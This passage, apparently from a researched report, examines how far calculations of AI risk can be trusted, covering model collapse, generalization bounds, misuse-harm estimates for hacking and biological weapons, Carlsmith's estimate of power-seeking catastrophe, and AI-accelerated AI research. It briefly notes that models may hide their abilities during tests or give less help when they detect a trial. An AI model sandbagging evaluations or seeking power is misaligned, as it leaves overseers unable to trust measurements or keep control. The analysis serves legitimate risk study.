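Many of these theorems also depend on conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, whatever the method. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among recent AI results. If these refutations are correct, every limit derived from the hypothesis has lost its proof.

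### Models trained on their own output

As AI-written text spread across the internet, some researchers predicted that later models trained on it would get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse and presented the case for this prediction in *Nature* in 2024.

A bell curve shows how it works. Draw $n$ numbers from one, estimate its average and spread from them, draw $n$ new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance (the square of the spread) is on average slightly too small, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After $g$ rounds, the expected variance has shrunk by a factor of

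$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{g}$$

This has the same form as LeCun's formula. With 100 numbers per round, 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and almost none after 1,000. Correcting the estimate for its bias only slows the decline. Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

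In each round, the new data replaced the old. AI developers can instead keep the text they already have, and in 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they calculated how much error comes from noise in the training data. If synthetic data replace the earlier data, each generation adds the same amount of error. If synthetic data are added to the earlier data, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, because its mistakes are diluted in a growing dataset.

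| Generations | Error if new data replace old | Error if new data join old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

Their experiments with language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, showed the same contrast. Loss rose steadily when synthetic data replaced real data and stayed about level when synthetic data was added to the real data.

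Keeping all the data still has drawbacks. Each model trains on more data than the last, which takes more compute. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, if the synthetic data is not given less weight. An error of 1.64 instead of 1 also matters to a developer who wants the best possible model.

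In practice, developers have used a great deal of synthetic data, and their models have kept improving. They also check the data before training on it, a step that neither calculation includes. If a model writes 50 solutions to a programming problem and a computer keeps only the three that pass the tests, the new data contain information that the model did not have. The theory of collapse applies more directly to unfiltered web text, where no developer controls the share written by AI.

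### Bounds above 100%

Statisticians have long calculated generalization bounds, which are limits on how badly a trained model could do on examples it has not seen. These bounds tend to be far too pessimistic for neural networks.

Take one fixed network and test it on $n$ random examples. The probability that its error rate on them understates its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training, however, picks one network out of a huge number of candidates, and might pick one that merely got lucky on the training examples. If the network has $W$ parameters of 32 bits each, there are $2^{32W}$ candidates. Multiplying the probability by that number and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

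$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{32W\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters to sort 50,000 small images into ten categories. It made almost no errors on those images, so the formula puts an upper limit of about 1,900% on its error rate for new images. That limit is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Lowering it to 10% would have required about 1.8 billion images. The network's measured error rate on new images was between 11% and 14%.

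They then gave every training image a random label. The same network learned these labels perfectly too, but did no better than guessing on new images. A limit based only on the network's size and design is the same in both experiments, so it must be loose enough to allow the random-label result. It therefore cannot explain why the network did well on new images after training on real labels.

Later bounds take account of the particular network that training produced. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy measured how much random noise they could add to a trained network's parameters before its accuracy suffered. A network that tolerates a lot of noise doesn't depend on the exact value of each parameter, so training has in effect chosen among far fewer candidates. For a simple task with handwritten digits, they calculated upper limits on the error rate of 16% to 22%, while the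 true rate was about 3%. These limits were far below the earlier 1,900%, but testing the network on a few thousand spare images would have given a much closer estimate.

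## How far can calculated sizes of AI harm be trusted?

Nobody can test how much harm criminals will do with a model before its developer releases it, so analysts calculate the harm from its parts. Every part is uncertain, and the errors multiply when the parts are combined. By contrast, a statistician can check a bound on a network's error rate by testing the network on images it wasn't trained on.

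### How the calculation works

The regulator with the $100 million limit considered only break-ins at companies. A fuller calculation repeats the same multiplication for each pathway, meaning each broad kind of attack, such as email fraud against individuals or ransomware against large companies. Anterola and colleagues write the extra harm from an AI as

$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

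For each pathway $j$, $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that one succeeds and $h$ is the harm when it does. The values marked 0 describe crime without AI. The formula subtracts the harm from that crime because it would have happened anyway. An AI can raise any of the three factors. If it raises all of them by half, the total harm is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times as large.

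Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn the formula into a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a set of scenarios, break each into steps, and use crime statistics and past cases to estimate the harm that would occur without AI. They then pick tests that indicate how capable an AI is, ask experts how each input would change as the test scores rise, and combine the answers.

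To link test scores to crime, an expert assumes that one task from a test is the hardest the AI can reliably do. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with that AI would complete a certain step of an attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from the test score to the chance of success. Experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of possible yearly damage.

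*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine hacking scenarios. Estimating one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so nine human experts estimated only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to simulate five security experts with different backgrounds.

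In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, their success probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts therefore expected AI to add far more total harm, in some cases over ten times as much.

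The human estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a value for crime with AI that was a third of the value for crime without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was assumed to be.

For two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 made crime less harmful. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the simulated experts often replaced baseline ranges that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and says that publishing them lets critics point to the input they dispute.

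In a small check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a security expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. Experts may therefore be able to catch badly wrong inputs, at least in fields with decades of records.

### An estimate of $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues used the same approach in July 2026 to estimate how much extra damage hackers would do each year if a public service gave anyone access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten pathways, then assumed how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed. The table combines some of the pathways.

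| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success without AI | Success of extra attempts | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing account details | $80bn | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Simple malware | $40bn | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Email fraud against businesses | $85bn | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55bn | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.3bn |
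| Break-ins at large companies | $150bn | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0bn |
| The most sophisticated attacks | $90bn | 2–5% | 10–20% | 0.1–1% | $0.3bn |
| Total | $500bn | | | | $67.9bn |

In the first row, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 20%, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. At $10,000 each, 1.92 million successes cost $19.2 billion.

The $500 billion total has some evidence behind it. To produce it, researchers reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. The FBI's total for 2024 was $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much, but it counts only losses that victims report, mostly in the United States, while the larger figure covers the whole world and includes the cost of defence. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's number as a lower bound.

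Almost everything else in the table is what they call their own "priors", starting assumptions they expect better data to replace. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. About 73% of the extra harm comes from the first four rows, but they warn that this pattern results from how they divided the total.

The calculation leaves out two large effects, one that would raise the estimate and one that would lower it. It counts only the extra attempts, which assumes that AI does not help criminals who were already active. If their success rates rose to the same levels, the extra harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defences cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

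They compare the result with $1 billion, the damage figure in the California and New York laws. The comparison is loose because the laws concern a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Still, the estimate for public access stays above $1 billion even if the baseline is only $100 billion, and it would be about $2.3 billion if the baseline were as low as the losses reported to the FBI.

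The estimates for other ways of releasing the model are much less secure because they depend on multipliers for which Anterola and colleagues have no source. These multipliers double the estimated harm to $136 billion if anyone can download the model, and cut it to $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it. Anterola and colleagues suggest treating the multipliers as targets for an auditor to check. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to show that its safeguards cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them.

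#### A threshold without the dollars

The 60% success rate for break-ins at large companies comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over completely, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying experts' probabilities for its separate phases, and got 8.4%. They report the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. Neither method measures success against a real company.

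However, the test result accounts for only about a quarter of the total. If the model had never finished the simulated attack, the estimate would have been $49.9 billion instead of $67.9 billion. By this calculation, even a model that cannot break into a company network by itself would be at about 50 times the $1 billion mark, so the dollar figure can't be used to decide which models need extra safeguards.

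Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed capability threshold on the test itself. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the simulated attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues state that this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed.

They also wanted to prevent one lucky run from triggering it, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This safeguard doesn't work because, with the kind of interval they chose, even one success in a thousand attempts puts the lower end above zero. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5% would solve the problem. GPT-5.5 would then need more trials, because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

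Koessler and colleagues recommended using a limit on harm to set the threshold for ability. Here the analysts calculated the harm first but did not use the result to set the ability threshold. Their harm estimate is still a reason to care about the threshold.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a harm estimate is the product of six factors, and each is uncertain by a factor of three. More exactly, the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is ln 3, so the true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess about 68% of the time. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the standard deviation for the product is

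$$\sigma = \ln 3 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 2.69$$

A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, and $e^{1.645 \times 2.69}$ is about 84, so the true harm could be up to 84 times higher or lower than the estimate. For an estimate of $1 billion, the range would be $12 million to $84 billion.

Learning one of the six factors exactly only narrows the range from a factor of 84 to a factor of 57. Errors that tend to go in the same direction widen it much more:

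| Correlation between any two errors | 90% range, each way |
|---|---|
| None | Factor of 84 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 520 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 3,900 |

There are good reasons to expect such correlations. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. Murray and colleagues point out that if an AI model hides its abilities during tests, the estimates for all scenarios will be too low. They also expect more criminals to attempt attacks that are more likely to succeed, but leave this link out of their risk model for simplicity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that an attack can spread from one computer system to connected ones, so the damage from separate attacks isn't independent.

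Errors can also cancel. Anterola and colleagues fixed the total harm without AI at $500 billion, so if they overstated the number of attacks on some pathway, they must have understated the damage or the success rate to match. Their result depends mainly on the total, the proportional rise in attempts, and how the success rate of the extra attempts compares with the old rate. Three independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of three, give a 90% range of about a factor of 23 each way instead of 84. An estimate is much more reliable if the analyst starts from a measured total and asks how much AI would change it.

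How far an estimate is from the threshold matters as much as how wide its range is. With those three errors, there would be about a 1% chance that the true harm from public access is below $1 billion. For vetted customers, the estimate is $0.3 billion and the invented access multiplier adds a fourth error, so there would be about a 30% chance that the true harm is above $1 billion. The same rough model can therefore support a fairly confident warning about public release but almost no reassurance about restricted release. Both percentages assume that the errors are unbiased and that the formula has the right structure, so they don't account for the argument failure that Ord and colleagues describe.

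#### The average is higher than the best guess

Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, and multiplying best guesses does not give that average. Suppose the damage per attack is equally likely to be a third of the best guess or three times it. The average is then 1.67 times the best guess, because the high case adds more than the low case subtracts. For the six-factor estimate with independent errors, the average is about 37 times the product of the best guesses.

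In the hacking study, the average of the human experts' harm distribution was above the middle half of the results, so a few extreme combinations accounted for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think their method probably still understates the total, because they ask experts how uncertain they are about the *typical* damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. They recommend modelling the rare, enormous cases separately. Those cases matter most for a safety threshold, and there is the least data on them.

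### Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe

Researchers can survey victims of hacking, but they have no comparable data for estimating the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity, so all the inputs to such an estimate are judgements. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It divides the event into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

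| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | First five raised by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that makes plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 78% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 96% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but looks attractive anyway | 40% | 48% |
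| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 78% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 48% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

Few people can confidently tell a 40% chance from a 48% chance, yet raising five of the inputs by the same proportion, a fifth, multiplies the result by about 2.5. Lowering the same five by a fifth gives 1.7%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022, about a year after publishing it, wrote that it had risen to more than 10%. A modest shift in every input would produce a change of about that size.

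#### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Critics object that an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies out to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but there are two general reasons to distrust such numbers.

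People rarely give probabilities close to 100%. If an event with a 50% chance is divided into ten steps that must all happen, the steps need to average about 93% each. Someone who cautiously puts every step at 80% will estimate the event's chance at 11%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a disaster requires three steps, each with a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Without knowing which is true, each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct answer is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%, almost three times as high.

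The usual reply is that the multiplication is exact. If each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, their product is the probability that every step occurs, even if the steps aren't independent. Carlsmith states every premise in this conditional form and includes an appendix on the dangers of arguments with many steps.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) offers a different reply. It multiplies the chances of seven events and concedes that this structure makes small answers nearly inevitable. To show that the method can also produce large answers, the paper applies the same seven steps to the year 2100 and gets about 41%. That requires an average of about 88% per step, compared with about 52% for an answer of 1%. But this doesn't show that the probabilities for 2043 were right, because an author who underrated every step by the same proportion would still see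 the answer rise with more time.

Dividing an event into steps has advantages too. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Putting a number on each detail helps correct this. Dividing the event also shows where two people disagree. Murray and colleagues found that finer steps are easier to estimate and to match to a test. However, the experts may each imagine a different attack, in which case the combined numbers describe no real one. Murray and colleagues stop dividing when they think another split would add more error than it removes.

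#### The routes left out

A chain of steps describes one way for the event to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the full probability of an existential outcome $E$ as

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

where $C$ is the particular catastrophe that the analyst has modelled. The last term covers every other route, such as a gradual loss of control with no single disaster. An analyst may drop it only by assuming that it is zero. Carlsmith was open about this and described the 5% as the chance of one specific kind of catastrophe, but people often quote it as the risk from AI as a whole.

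Calculations of hacking damage have the same gap. Risk analysts usually add a "leak" term for routes that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Their scenarios also lean towards attacks that were already common, which they consider reasonable for a one-year forecast. Unlisted routes can only add to the probability. For example, if an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

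Listing many required steps tends to lower an estimate, and listing many alternative routes tends to raise it. Grossi rearranged the steps of one estimate and showed how much this choice of structure matters. Anyone who uses such an estimate should see the result under at least two reasonable structures.

#### Asking for the answer directly

People can also skip the steps and name a probability directly. In a large survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median matches Carlsmith's first estimate, but the match confirms very little when answers are so scattered, and the survey set no deadline and covered every kind of AI catastrophe.

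Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and about 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The simulated security experts in the hacking study also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Analysts who replace people with models to save time may get a narrower range without new evidence for it.

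### Why biological weapons have no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried to repeat their calculation for AI that helps people make biological weapons, counting deaths instead of dollars, but stopped before reaching a number. Hacking happens constantly, so researchers have rough data on how often people try it, how often they succeed and what it costs. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the historical rate is effectively zero. Researchers have no observed rate for completing every stage of such an attack, and any death toll would be hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each factor, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

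Some estimates of AI harm divide an attacker's work into stages. Some stages mainly require information, which AI already provides well. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. Other stages require physical materials and practical skill. Because every stage must succeed, a large improvement at an easy stage changes little if another stage is still hard. If the hardest stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole plan has at most a 1% chance, however good the advice on the other stages.

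This is somewhat reassuring, but Anterola and colleagues think it may not last. An attacker may have several ways to get through a hard stage, and a calculation that treats them as one will understate the risk. Better design software and automated laboratories could also make some practical skill unnecessary. They propose that a future threshold should respond only to improvement at the hard stages, because improvement at the easy ones would already trigger it. Nobody has yet published the estimates such a threshold would need.

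Some companies have added safeguards without knowing the expected harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" level for biology, but treated the model as though it had. This approach depends on tests that can detect danger, and it does not show how much safeguarding is enough.

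### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the specialists' median estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

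Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. SecureBio, which created the test, found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. Most of the specialists were wrong by at least five years about the only part of the forecast that could be checked. Their conditional estimate then implied a risk five times higher than their initial estimate.

The epidemic figures will be hard to check for a very long time. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

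Trials can test the middle claim, that AI helps people do the work. Results have been weaker than the test scores suggest. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Reviewers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In Anthropic's own trials, participants who wrote laboratory protocols with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small, that the results were reported without confidence intervals, and that a model that detected the trial might have given less help than it could.

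Writing a protocol is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

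This is the best kind of evidence available for any input to a biological harm estimate, but it does not establish whether the AI of mid-2025 slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success. It also measures only one factor for one group of people, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. Still, it is a reason not to infer a large increase in risk directly from the virology scores. The models had beaten experts on the written test, yet novices who used such models did not clearly outperform novices with a search engine.

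The estimate for hacking is hard to check, even though the large number of incidents should make it easier. An extra $67.9 billion a year would be a rise of about 14% on the $500 billion baseline, but that baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a rise of that size would not be detectable. Reported losses are measured more consistently, but losses reported to the FBI grew by about a third between 2023 and 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Other causes of that growth could easily hide a 14% effect.

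Counting crimes involving AI is no simpler. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that scams and fraud using AI-generated content were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are was still limited. Murray and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind study that drew on more than 12,000 real cases of people using AI in cyberattacks to identify typical attacks, but did not add up the damage.

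Murray and colleagues intend to test parts of their model by publishing predictions before trials that compare hackers with and without AI. Their model also predicts that once AI can do every task on one of their two hacking tests, each ransomware group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. They warn that it would still be hard to tell which AI model had caused the increase, because AI and crime are both changing quickly. A match would support their figure for the number of attempts, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the damage per attack, one of the inputs on which their experts disagreed most.

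## Can theory say when AI research will speed itself up?

A harm estimate for a model goes out of date when a better model replaces it, and the time between models may be shrinking. AI systems already help with AI research. If they come to do nearly all of it, each generation could bring the next one sooner. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, recursive self-improvement. In a simple theory, whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on a single number, $r$, but researchers' estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of the threshold between the two.

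### The threshold at r = 1

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Suppose the chips stay the same and AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the research done each month. But good ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling takes more research than the last. The number $r$ compares the two effects. It is how many times software efficiency, $S$, doubles each time the total research done so far, $R$, doubles:

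$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

To double $S$ once, $R$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. The AI doing that research is twice as productive as it was last time. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the previous one:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, the factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows, even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it. The last column of the table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

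| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling, compared with the first | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8× as long | 33,000× as long | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 5.7× | 25 months |
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 0.31× | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61× | 0.007× | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. At an $r$ of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just over nine months. That can't happen, so $r$ must fall at some point as the software approaches the limits of what the chips can do. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

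The threshold at $r = 1$ also matters less for safety than it seems to. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 1,000-fold gain takes more than six years. If full automation cut the first doubling to a month, the same gain would take about two years at an $r$ of 0.8, which is below the threshold and so supposedly safe. Anyone preparing safeguards needs to know both $r$ and how fast progress would be when full automation begins.

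### Estimates on both sides of the line

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated $r$ for several kinds of software, including chess programs (about 0.8) and image recognition (about 1.4). In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that the feedback loop could well outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and Tom Houlden then forecast how fast the loop would run. Their median for $r$ was 1.2, and their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, the lowest and highest values in the table.

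*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. These also fall on both sides of 1, which the post attributes to poor data on research inputs and outputs.

The estimate of $r$ depends on how research effort is defined. Suppose training methods for language models become three times as efficient each year, which is 1.58 doublings. If effort means the number of researchers, and that doubles every year, $r$ is 1.58. If effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, and the combined total quadruples every year, $r$ is 0.79. If efficiency instead grows sixfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues cite, both definitions give an $r$ above 1. So the rate of algorithmic progress, the measurement that undermined Cotra's forecast, matters just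 as much here.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

The formula assumes that research effort grows in step with the AI's productivity. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If a lab has a thousand ideas and enough chips to test ten, a better supply of ideas helps only a little.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one resource can replace another. With labour $L$, compute $K$ and equal weight on each, research effort is

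$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows what happens if AI multiplies a lab's research labour and the compute for experiments does not grow at all.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 5× | 16× |
| 1 | 10× | Unlimited |
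| 2.6 | 36× | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, research effort has a limit that adding AI researchers cannot raise. At exactly 1, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only about 1.4, so the threshold for accelerating progress rises to $r > 2$.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured each lab's research compute, they got about 2.6, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When they instead measured how many experiments the lab could run at the scale of the leading models, they got roughly zero, which means that labour can't replace compute. The two measures differ because leading models grow quickly, so a lab can have far more chips than before and still not be able to run more experiments of that size. Which estimate is right depends on whether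 researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data from four companies are not enough to settle that.

OpenAI has cruder evidence from a survey that asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the agents were equivalent to having 1.7 times the people or 1.4 times the compute. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that researchers would find it harder to lose compute than to lose the same share of their colleagues.

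### What the companies' own records show

By late 2026 there were measurements from inside three companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and studying data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

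This was more than most people had predicted. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR had reasoned that diminishing returns would make a clear acceleration hard without a large increase in some input. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

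The 1.9 estimate depends on the comparison used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic had been improving more slowly than the frontier. For example, a company that went from gaining 10 index points a year to gaining 19 would have almost doubled its own pace, but if the frontier had been gaining 14, the company's new pace would be only about 1.4 times the frontier's earlier one. METR warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

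Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means the most important measurement in this area rests largely on METR's judgement.

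In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company as much. For example, if AI makes half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast.

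OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and bad at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Researchers also said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

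OpenAI acknowledged that more activity does not necessarily mean faster progress. On its version of Epoch AI's index, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since late 2024. That is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, far smaller than Anthropic's, although the two rates come from different versions of the index.

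Google DeepMind found an even smaller effect. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier report unless things had changed very quickly.

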